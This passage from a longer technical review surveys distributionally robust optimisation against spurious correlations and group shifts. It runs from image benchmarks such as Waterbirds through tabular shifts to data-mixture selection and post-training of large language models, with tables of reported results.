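Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. A network must decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, about 95% of each kind appear on the matching background:

| | Land background | Water background |
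|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A network that uses only the background classifies 95% of these images correctly, but it misclassifies every bird in the two small groups. The background is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the label in most of the training data but doesn't determine it, while the bird is the *core feature*.

Two other datasets have the same structure. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Sentence pairs containing words such as "never" are usually contradictions, so the pairs that break this pattern form the small groups.

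Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned standard pretrained networks with average training and with group DRO. They repeated this with a much stronger penalty on large weights and with *early stopping*, which means ending training after a few passes through the data. The test accuracies were:

| Dataset and setting | Worst group, average training | Worst group, group DRO | Overall, average training | Overall, group DRO |
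|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
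| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

With standard settings, both methods fitted nearly every training example, so there was almost no training loss left to redistribute between groups. Group DRO made no difference on CelebA and hardly any on MultiNLI, though it gained 17 points on Waterbirds.

The strong penalty was 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It kept the networks from fitting every training image, so the two methods traded off accuracy between groups differently. On Waterbirds, average training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. A stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked.

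Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO improves worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points. Some rows of their table show a much larger gap, mainly because strong regularisation made training on the average loss worse on the small groups. With each method at its best setting in the table, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is higher by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO lost 15.4 points on the smallest group and 1.0 on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n to the training loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant that the developer tunes. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the largest group.

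### A new head on the same features

These gains could come from better features or from a head that relies less on the background. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first checked what the network had learned about birds from average training. Worst-group accuracy on their version of Waterbirds was 73.8%, and it rose to 93.7% without retraining when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. They also trained a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images and 94.0% on grey ones. Both networks had learned to recognise the birds, but their heads gave too much weight to the background.

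Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the head and fitted a new one to a small dataset in which every group was equally common. The new head is a logistic regression, which bases its decision on a weighted sum of the features. They fitted it ten times on different balanced subsets and averaged the weights. The worst-group accuracies below include results on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. The task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions, for example, a religion or gender.

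| Dataset | Average training | Same features, new head | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

The new head did about as well as group DRO on three datasets and three points worse on MultiNLI. The new head also lowered overall accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds, but group DRO lowered it by a similar amount. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, whereas the new head needs them only for the validation data, which developers normally use to choose settings. Fitting the new head to the old training images worked less well.

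This comparison still leaves open whether group DRO learns better features, since its features might also improve with a new head. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by fitting new heads to the features from both kinds of training. On Waterbirds, the original networks had worst-group accuracies of 68.8% with average training and 90.6% with group DRO. With new heads, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no robust training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points once every network had a new head. (One of the six, a set of chest X-rays, had no group labels for training, so they could not run group DRO on it.)

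Fitting a new head did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on satellite images, where the new head was fitted to more recent data than the network was trained on. Group DRO training had thus already produced a nearly optimal head. When training ran too long, worst-group accuracy often collapsed, but a new head could largely restore it, so the features must still have contained the necessary information.

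The strong weight penalty also seems to act mainly on the head. On CelebA, networks trained without any penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy with their original heads and the highest with new heads. Sagawa and colleagues' advice to regularise strongly is therefore sound for using the network as trained, but it may not help someone who wants only the features.

Pretraining mattered far more than the choice of objective. A network pretrained without any Waterbirds images reached 88.2% with a new head, and fine-tuning its features on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%. For a larger network, whose pretraining data already included many of the bird species, fine-tuning raised the figure from 94.0% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning. But on the other image datasets, training improved the features of every network they tried. Group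 DRO and average training also produced about equally good features on those datasets, wherever the researchers could compare the two.

### When the features are missing

A new head cannot use information that the representation has lost. Kirichenko and colleagues tested for this loss using images made of two halves. The upper half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the lower half showed something harder to recognise, which determined the label. If the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group. A new head could still recover the answer with high accuracy when the lower half showed a coat or a dress, but not when it showed a car or a truck. If the halves disagreed in only 1% of the training images, a new head came close to the best possible accuracy even for cars and trucks. These networks had no pretraining, so they must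 have learned the features from the training images.

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect worse. It proves that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on such data learns the spurious feature quickly but barely moves from its random initialization on the core feature. The theorem covers a much smaller network than those in the experiments, and a new head may be able to use even a faint trace of a feature. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't count on average training to preserve every feature.

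The experiments are also a more favourable case for average training than a set of different tasks would be. A bird's shape predicts the label in all four Waterbirds groups, so learning it helps to minimise the average loss. In the earlier example with five vocals listeners and 50 tempo listeners, storing vocals helped only the five. The success of new heads on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that average training preserves features that only a rare task needs. Most of the gains from group DRO came from the shared head, so they do not show that DRO would improve a representation for tasks that each get their own head.

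### Balancing the data

If the problem is mainly that the head follows the largest groups, simpler training might work as well as group DRO. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tried two simple methods. One draws examples from every group equally often. The other discards data until every group is as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. They ran 50 random combinations of settings for each method, with five runs of each, and obtained these worst-group accuracies:

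| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Discarding data | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

The three methods that use group labels were statistically indistinguishable except on MultiNLI, where group DRO was more than eight points ahead. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because negation words help the classifier on only a small proportion of examples. Training after discarding data was seven times faster than training with group DRO.

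*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) offers an explanation of why less data can help linear classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible margin. The position of the boundary depends on the most extreme examples. If extreme values are fairly common, a large group contains more of them than a small one and pushes the boundary towards the small group. Making the groups equal in size removes this imbalance.

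Average training also did far better here than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, with 85.5% on Waterbirds instead of 60.0%. Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point for every method, including average training, by worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for average training and 14.9 points for group DRO. Knowing the groups when choosing a model therefore improved accuracy by about twice the seven-point gap between group DRO and average training.

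The obvious baseline for a developer with many tasks is to sample all tasks equally often and choose the model that performs best on its worst task. Collins and colleagues did not include this baseline in their alphabet experiments.

### Outliers and imperfect groups

Without group labels, a developer can still apply CVaR or a chi-squared ball to individual examples, but mislabelled examples then tend to get extra weight. DORO, a 2021 method, discards a small fraction of the highest-loss examples at each training step and applies DRO to the rest. The fraction is hard to choose because rare groups have high losses too. In Waterbirds, 1% of the training set is 48 images, so discarding 1% could remove most of the 56 waterbirds on land.

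Labels also fail to help if they describe the wrong groups. Suppose a developer divides Waterbirds only by type of bird. A network that uses only the background then has a 5% error rate on both waterbirds and landbirds, so group DRO has no worse-performing group to give more weight to. It cannot give more weight to just the waterbirds on land, because they share a group with the far more numerous waterbirds on water.

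Even correctly defined groups can have too few training examples to represent them well. The 56 training images of waterbirds on land may differ in many ways from later ones, but group DRO assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) addresses this problem with an ambiguity set that allows any mixture of the groups and also lets every example move a limited distance without changing its label. The limit is ε/√n for a group of n examples, so images in the smallest Waterbirds group can move about eight times as far as those in the largest. The paper also cites work by Zhou and others (2021) on imperfect groups.

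They measure this distance between the features in the layer below the head, because small changes to pixels often mean little. But the network can weaken the protection by rescaling its features. If the features become ten times larger and the head's weights ten times smaller, the predictions stay the same, but a given limit on the distance covers only a tenth of the original change. A penalty on large weights would counteract this.

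Jo and colleagues tested their method on new splits of standard datasets, in which the examples of a small group differ between training and testing. Their method remained accurate, while existing robust methods consistently failed. The corresponding shift for tasks would be a familiar task receiving new kinds of input, as when a known listener starts playing another genre.

### Robust training with frozen features

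Recent work on tabular data gives further evidence about where the gains come from. A *tabular foundation model* is a network trained on many datasets to make predictions from tables. Given a new table with labelled rows, it predicts the label of a further row by in-context learning. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies DRO to one such model, TabPFN-3, while keeping nearly all of it frozen.

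In its last step, TabPFN-3 compares the new row with the labelled rows and distributes a total weight of 1, called attention, among them. The predicted probability of a class is the sum of the attention on rows with that label. Kim and colleagues train only a small network of 8,320 parameters (0.016% of the model) that rescales the numbers used in this comparison. The representation of each row stays the same, but the amount of attention it gets can change.

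One simulation had two groups that each made up 45% of the training data and two that each made up 5%. After robust training, the share of attention that the typical row from a small group gave to rows from its own group rose from 23% to 56%. For rows from the large groups, this share fell from 97% to 64%.

Kim and colleagues apply group DRO without group labels by clustering the model's representations of the training rows within each class and using the clusters as groups. On five standard datasets, covering topics such as income and loan defaults, mean worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 72.6%. The average over groups also rose, from 73.8% to 79.3%, but it counts every group equally, so accuracy on the original mix of groups could still have fallen.

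To see which part of the model matters, they also trained other parts in the same way. The worst-group accuracies, again averaged over the five datasets, were:

| Part trained | Share of parameters | Average training | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 99.2% | 48.4% | 68.9% |
| Whole model | about 100% | 48.0% | 69.0% |
| Decoder | 0.8% | 48.7% | 71.9% |
| Attention rescaling only | 0.016% | 47.3% | 72.6% |

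The encoder here is everything before the final prediction step, and the decoder is that step. Further training on the average loss made little difference, whichever part was trained, so the gains came from DRO itself. DRO on the encoder alone added about 20 points, so changing the features can help the worst group. But changing only how the model uses its features helped more and took a tenth of the time. The whole model includes the rescaling network, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain its lower accuracy. More likely, training so many parameters on one small dataset caused overfitting.

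These results support the earlier finding that training on average loss leaves enough information in the features. They also cover model selection without group labels, which had been the weak point in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments. Kim and colleagues obtained similar gains, averaging 19 points, with four other tabular models.

### Shifts across hospitals, places and years

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset whose test deliberately targets the feature that misleads the network. Shifts in practice can be less clear-cut. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a network for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal markers in the X-rays, and these markers differed between hospitals. Similarly, in the chest X-rays that Izmailov and colleagues studied, most images of a collapsed lung also show a drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A new head rarely improved worst-group performance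 on these images, perhaps because the networks already weighted their features well.

WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks, includes data with recorded shifts of this kind. One task is to identify 62 types of building and land use in satellite images. The training images date from before 2016 and the test images from later, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model is least accurate. When Izmailov and colleagues wrote, the best published result was 47.6% and the next best 35.5%. They reached 50.6% by training a stronger pretrained network to minimise average loss and giving it a new head. However, they trained the head on newer validation images, which most competing methods used only to choose settings.

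Researchers had paid less attention to shifts in tables, as *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) points out, although credit scoring and medical diagnosis often depend on them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced a benchmark called WhyShift, with which they compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. They also estimated how much of each fall in accuracy came from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, as opposed to a change in the inputs alone. Some of their results were:

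| Prediction and shift | Fall in accuracy | Share due to a changed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

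The last shift is artificial, made by resampling data on Californians. Among the 169 natural shifts that lowered accuracy by more than eight points, a change in the relation between features and label was the main cause in at least 80%.

In the Puerto Rico example, much of the fall in accuracy arose because the original data did not record how well people spoke English, which affects income differently in the two places. Adding this variable reduced the fall from 10.3 points to 2.1. DRO could not have done the same with the original inputs, because the model must make the same prediction for two Californians who differ only in their English. Giving more weight to one of them changes the prediction for both.

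Liu and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed across shifts and that DRO was sensitive to its settings. Collections of decision trees were competitive without a robust objective, although they also lost accuracy. A small amount of validation data from the new location helped a lot.

A 2026 benchmark by Wang and others, cited by Li and colleagues, measures how DRO methods perform on the later data under several kinds of shift. In *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, a talk on the WhyShift project and related work, Namkoong presented an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that differed in model type, ambiguity set, the radius of that set and the method for choosing settings. Model type mattered most, and trees performed much better than the other types. The effect of the ambiguity set depended on the outcome being predicted, and DRO was unreliable even when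 measured by accuracy in the worst state.

DRO with a KL ball improved performance in the worst state for predicting public health insurance. When Namkoong and his collaborators trained tree-based models on the worst-case distribution it had found, accuracy rose in the worst of 50 states but fell substantially overall. The worst-case distributions generally did not match real states. Namkoong proposes designing ambiguity sets from recorded shifts instead of choosing them for mathematical convenience. In his tests, results varied a lot depending on which variables he allowed to shift.

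Kim and colleagues obtained better results on income data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. They trained on one state, tested on another, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing demographic group there. Besides group DRO on clusters, they tried a method that represents different environments explicitly. It forms several subsets of the training data, uses each as context for the frozen model, and treats the predictions from each as the label probabilities of a separate environment. The ambiguity set contains mixtures of these environments and allows a limited change in the inputs.

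| Training state and test state | Original model | Group DRO on clusters | Mixtures of environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Massachusetts, Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Michigan, Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Both methods improved two of the three transfers and made the third, from Massachusetts, worse. The original Massachusetts model already served its worst group fairly well. Group DRO also lowered worst-group accuracy within Massachusetts, from 77.0% to 70.9%. The clusters only estimate the demographic groups, so emphasising the worst cluster may do more harm than good when the model has no serious problem with those groups. A developer with labelled data from even a few such groups could check how well the model serves them before using DRO.

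These experiments all include worst-group performance in the score, and DRO looks less attractive if shifts don't tend to fall where the model is weak. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) models a shift as many small random changes spread across the whole distribution. It argues that worst-case methods may be too conservative for many applications, and notes that models of random shift have worked well for changes over time in refugee placement.

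Suppose there are n equally common tasks and their mix changes by a small chi-squared distance r. By the chi-squared bound, a change in the worst direction raises the expected loss by √r times the standard deviation of the task losses. A change in a random direction is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, and its typical effect is smaller by a factor of √(n − 1), so with 101 tasks it is a tenth of the worst case. The worst case is more relevant if people seek out a model's weaknesses, as fraudsters do when they repeat whatever gets past a bank's classifier.

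## Experiments in training large language models

In *pretraining*, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources. People later use the same model to write programs, summarise contracts or solve maths problems. Its developer must choose the *data mixture*, the share of training text from each source, without knowing the mix of later tasks. Doubling the share of code helps only if those tasks benefit more from code than from the text it replaces.

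DRO can hedge only across groups that the developer has defined, and text has no natural division into tasks. Researchers have grouped text by source, topic and the type of word the model must fill in, and have grouped problems used in training by difficulty. The groups usually share one output layer, so, as with Waterbirds, a better result on the worst group may not come from better features. Tests on tasks outside the groups are a better measure of the representation.

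### Topics and types of word

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, used topics as groups and minimised CVaR over them. Some topics are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted a simple baseline model's loss from the model's loss, which gives a rough form of regret. They trained on a mix of Yelp reviews and news and tested on reviews alone, so the test measured robustness to new proportions of known topics. Perplexity, the exponential of the mean loss per token, was 5.5 points lower than when training minimised the average loss.

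In *Task-Robust Pre-Training for Worst-Case Downstream Adaptation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested their model on tasks not used in pretraining. BERT learns by filling in masked words. They split this into nine tasks, one for each part of speech: verbs, nouns, adjectives, determiners, adverbs, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions and interjections. At every step, they weighted each task in proportion to exp(α × loss).

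They kept α at 1, so a task whose loss is one unit higher gets 2.7 times the weight. These are the worst-case weights of a KL ball with λ = 1 and equal starting proportions, so the method is much milder than group DRO. Their convergence proof covers only convex losses and assumes that α keeps growing during training.

They then fine-tuned the model on each task in GLUE, a collection of language tests:

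| GLUE task | Original BERT | Nine tasks, no weighting | Nine tasks, weighted by loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 52.2 | 54.4 | 61.4 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 71.2 | 72.6 | 76.9 |
| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 66.4 | 68.2 | 70.7 |
| MNLI: the same, with more data | 84.6 | 84.9 | 85.6 |
| STS-B: how similar are two sentences? | 85.8 | 83.6 | 84.2 |
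| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 93.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| MRPC: is one sentence a paraphrase? | 88.9 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| QNLI: does a passage answer a question? | 90.5 | 89.1 | 88.6 |
| Reported average | 79.6 | 79.3 | 81.4 |

Only QNLI got worse compared with the same split without weighting. None of these tasks involves filling in a missing word, and fine-tuning fits a new head for each, so the gains suggest a better representation or at least a better starting point. But each task has only one reported score, with no measure of variation between runs, and scores on small datasets such as RTE tend to be unstable. CoLA's score is a correlation and most of the others are accuracies, so having the lowest number doesn't make it the worst task.

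The experiment does not show whether the worst-case objective was needed. Nouns and verbs are usually harder to guess than determiners and prepositions, so the weighting probably shifted training towards words that carry more meaning. A fixed mixture with extra nouns and verbs might have done as well, but Wang and colleagues did not include one.

They also argue that worst-case pretraining reduces the number of examples that the hardest later task needs. The main term in their bound is proportional to

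log(1 + (16L/ε) × √(2 × worst initial loss / μ))

where ε is the target accuracy, L limits how fast the loss changes and μ measures how strongly it curves. With L = μ = 1 and ε = 0.1, reducing the worst initial loss from 1 to 0.1 lowers this term by about a fifth. The argument assumes strongly convex losses and later tasks whose losses are mixtures of the training losses. Judging grammar is not a mixture of filling in nouns and filling in verbs, so the bound does not explain the result on CoLA.

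In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues pretrained an image model to reconstruct hidden parts of photographs and of matching maps of depth and object type. With a 50-class dataset, their weighting raised the score for labelling the objects in a scene from 51.9 to 61.5, and accuracy on depth from 52.1% to 74.1%. Image classification fell slightly, from 92.2% to 91.8%. An existing method that weights tasks by their estimated noise reached 54.5 on objects and 70.2% on depth. With the much larger ImageNet-1K dataset, the advantage of their weighting over that method shrank to 1.2 points on objects and 0.4 on depth. This fits the theoretical expectation that the choice of objective matters less as the amount of data grows.

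### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known method for choosing a data mixture by its worst case, in *DoReMi*. It works as follows.

1. Train a small *reference model* on the default mixture.
2. Train a *proxy model*, also small, with group DRO. The groups are the text sources, and the loss on each is its *excess loss*, the proxy's loss per token minus the reference model's.
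3. At each step, raise the weights of the sources with the highest excess loss by the exponential update.
4. Average the weights over the whole of this training run.
5. Train the large model on a mixture with these average weights, using the ordinary average loss.

The excess loss is an estimate of regret that takes little compute. Suppose the proxy's losses on web pages, encyclopedia articles and code are 3.2, 2.6 and 1.7, and the reference model's are 3.0, 2.5 and 1.2. Plain group DRO would give the most weight to web pages, which have the highest loss, but DoReMi gives the most to code, which has the highest excess loss, 0.5. Starting from equal weights, one update with a step size of 1 gives weights of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.41.

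The large model trains on a fixed data mixture, and the worst-case objective is used only to choose that mixture. Any gain in the large model therefore comes from a better mixture. In a convex problem, training this way would lose little, because the solution with the lowest worst-case loss also minimises the average loss under the final worst-case weights. This is not guaranteed for a neural network.

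Xie and colleagues used a proxy model with 280 million parameters to set the data mixture for a model with 8 billion. On the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, the new mixture raised average accuracy on downstream tasks by 6.5 percentage points over the default mixture, and the model reached the default's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. The tasks were mostly question answering from a few examples in the prompt, so they lay outside the training groups. If all the models train on the same number of tokens, the two small models, the proxy and its reference model, add about 7% to the training compute.

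In the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer who changes the architecture, the training settings or the list of sources must run the search for a data mixture again. DoReMi also relies on a good mixture for the proxy model being good for the large model. According to the survey, this may not hold, because code and mathematics speed up learning when the data budget is small, but more varied web text may matter more as the budget grows.

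How the text is divided into groups can also matter. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which grouping text by topic instead of source produced better models with the same mixing method and budget.

### DoReMi against methods that predict the best mixture

Newer methods, such as RegMix, train small models on many data mixtures, fit a formula or a regression that predicts the loss of any mixture, and choose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. These methods minimise the loss on validation text chosen by the developer, so they don't guard against high loss on the worst source.

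Two papers from 2026 compare both approaches. Yuan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting*, trained models with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from the Pile. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models*, trained much smaller models of the GPT-2 type on seven sources. The average accuracies on later tasks were:

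| Mixture | 1B model, 17 sources | 1B model, code and emails only | GPT-2 type, 7 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand (equal shares in last column) | 45.8% | 37.7% | 35.4% |
| DoReMi | 47.9% | 38.2% | 36.5% |
| RegMix | 48.2% | 33.2% | 35.7% |
| The paper's own method | 48.5% | 38.4% | 37.9% |

DoReMi beat the simple mixture every time, but by 0.5 to 2.2 points rather than 6.5. It was slightly behind RegMix in one test and ahead in the other two. When only code and emails were available, RegMix did roughly as well as guessing. Each paper's own method did best, as one might expect, but neither team had an obvious reason to favour DoReMi over RegMix.

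A simple baseline, training on the Pile's web-crawl text alone, scored 47.8%, only 0.1 points less than DoReMi with 17 sources.

Yuan and colleagues also criticise DoReMi as unstable. A language model usually sees each text only once, so the excess losses are noisy. The weights therefore swing widely throughout training, and their average can take a large part of the corpus to settle. Their method replaces the single set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, which makes the changes much smoother.

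Their criticism of how much computation DoReMi needs is less convincing. They rate it as more demanding than RegMix, but by their own figures DoReMi's search took about a third less computation than RegMix's on 17 sources and 86% less on two. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the large model took about 400 times as much computation as DoReMi's search. They used a proxy model with only 1 million parameters, and a larger one would need more computation.

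Both papers score mixtures by average accuracy, so they do not show whether DoReMi protects the source or later task on which a model is weakest. They do support the claim that a worst-case rule can find a reasonable mixture for average performance on new tasks.

### Reinforcement learning and problems of different difficulty

Much of the recent work on DRO concerns *post-training*, in which developers train a pretrained model further to follow instructions or solve problems. One common method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a problem and training makes successful attempts more likely. In GRPO, a popular version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that problem.

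In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sort maths problems into groups by how often at least one of eight recent attempts succeeded. Their Prompt-GDRO method weights the groups in training by an exponential rule based on recent loss. Rollout-GDRO keeps the weights equal but varies the number of attempts per problem across groups, with an average of four. In theory, the best number is proportional to the square root of a group's variance.

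They trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, on about 14,100 problems. The table shows the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

These gains are substantial, but they come from the best checkpoint of each run. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, also rose for every model, for example from 35.5% to 40.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model with Prompt-GDRO. The training problems were all mathematical, so this is some evidence of transfer to another subject.

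The worst-case objective probably contributes little to the improvement. Difficulty groups are unusual because a problem leaves the hardest group once the model learns to solve it. There is therefore no fixed worst group to protect, and the hardest group's success rate stays low by definition, however much the model improves. Extra weight on the hardest problems can also be useless, because when every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards are all equal and give GRPO no learning signal.

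The loss that sets the weights is also an odd measure of difficulty. GRPO standardises the rewards within each problem, so they average zero whether the model succeeds in one of four attempts or in three. At the start of an update, the loss is therefore only the penalty for moving away from the original model.

Panaganti and colleagues describe the effect as a curriculum that concentrates on problems at the edge of the model's ability. Rollout-GDRO supports this reading, since it gained about as much without giving hard problems more weight. In a separate small study on a standard maths dataset, they measured worst-group accuracy of 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an existing form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO.

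### A worst source that keeps changing

Even when groups are fixed, the group with the highest loss can change as the model learns. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that it changed 20 to 41 times per 1,000 steps on average, depending on the type of training. Older analyses of group DRO measure success against a single worst group over the whole run. The paper's measure, *dynamic minimax regret*, adds up, over all steps, the gap between the current worst-group loss and the lowest worst-group loss that any model could reach. Despite the name, it compares losses across groups without subtracting the best attainable loss on each one.

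At each step, the method trains on the one source with the highest sum of recent loss and a bonus, which grows while a source goes unused because its last measured loss becomes outdated. For convex losses, the average gap after T steps with K sources falls in proportion to (K/T)^¼, apart from logarithmic factors, and no method with the same information can do better. Halving the gap therefore takes 16 times as many steps, compared with four times as many under the older, weaker measure of success.

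They tested it in *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model imitates example answers, in *preference optimisation*, where it learns which of two answers people prefer, and in reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the accuracy with equal sampling of the sources, followed by that with their method:

| Training and model | Worst source | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2% → 28.5% | 39.4% → 37.9% |
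| Fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 24.2% | 26.0% → 25.3% |
| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8% → 79.3% | 80.5% → 81.6% |
| Preferences, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.8% → 77.4% | 81.1% → 81.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9% → 21.8% | 29.0% → 28.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, GLM4-9B | 77.9% → 84.9% | 84.1% → 87.7% |

The score on the worst source rose in all six cases, and the average score fell in three of them. The gain on the worst source in the first preference experiment averaged 2.6 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The seven-point gain for GLM4 is less certain than its size implies, because the worst-source scores of all four methods in that experiment are multiples of 1/86, which suggests a test set of only 86 questions and a gain of six correct answers.

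In the preference experiments, a rival method did about as well or slightly better on the worst source, with 80.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and 77.4% for Llama. It trains a specialist model for each source and uses the excess loss over that specialist. This excess loss is closer to true regret but takes much more computation, whereas Zang and colleagues' method adds almost nothing to training time.

Most of these tests used new examples from the same sources as the training data. The fine-tuning tests used separate benchmarks for maths and for following instructions, but the training data covered similar skills. The results therefore measure performance on known tasks more than on future ones.

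These results also don't show how much the constant tracking helped. In three cases, average accuracy rose along with accuracy on the worst source, so equal sampling had not been the best mixture even for the average. A useful control would record how often the method picked each source, then train another model on a fixed mixture with those proportions. If the second model did as well, the mixture would explain the gain, and following the worst source step by step would be unnecessary.

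### Learning from several teachers

*Distillation* trains a small student model to imitate larger or more specialised teacher models. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes training a student with 3 billion parameters on three teachers, which specialise in maths, code and following instructions. The student writes an answer, and the relevant teacher scores each token by how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's.

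Plain group DRO worked poorly here. The domain with the highest measured loss changed 52 times in 145 steps, often because of noise alone. When the loss on code briefly jumped to about 30 times its typical level, the weight on code rose from 0.30 to 0.56 and stayed high until the end. The teachers' scores also differ in scale, so a high loss does not necessarily mean the student is falling behind.

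Chen and colleagues changed the method in three ways. The weights react less when differences are within the noise, sudden jumps in loss have a limited effect, and the worst domain is the one that has slipped furthest from its own best level. The starting point is a rule that gives more training to domains where the student still has much to learn and is improving quickly. The worst-case step then moves the weights a limited distance from there. The table compares accuracies on two benchmarks per domain:

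| Benchmark | Fixed mixture | Group DRO | Earlier progress-based method | New method | New method without worst-case step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 (maths) | 23.3% | 23.9% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 26.2% |
| AIME25 (maths) | 23.3% | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.1% | 25.9% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (code) | 21.4% | 23.4% | 22.9% | 23.8% | 23.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 21.3% | 22.1% | 22.3% | 23.0% | 22.9% |
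| IFEval (instructions) | 72.4% | 74.0% | 74.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% |
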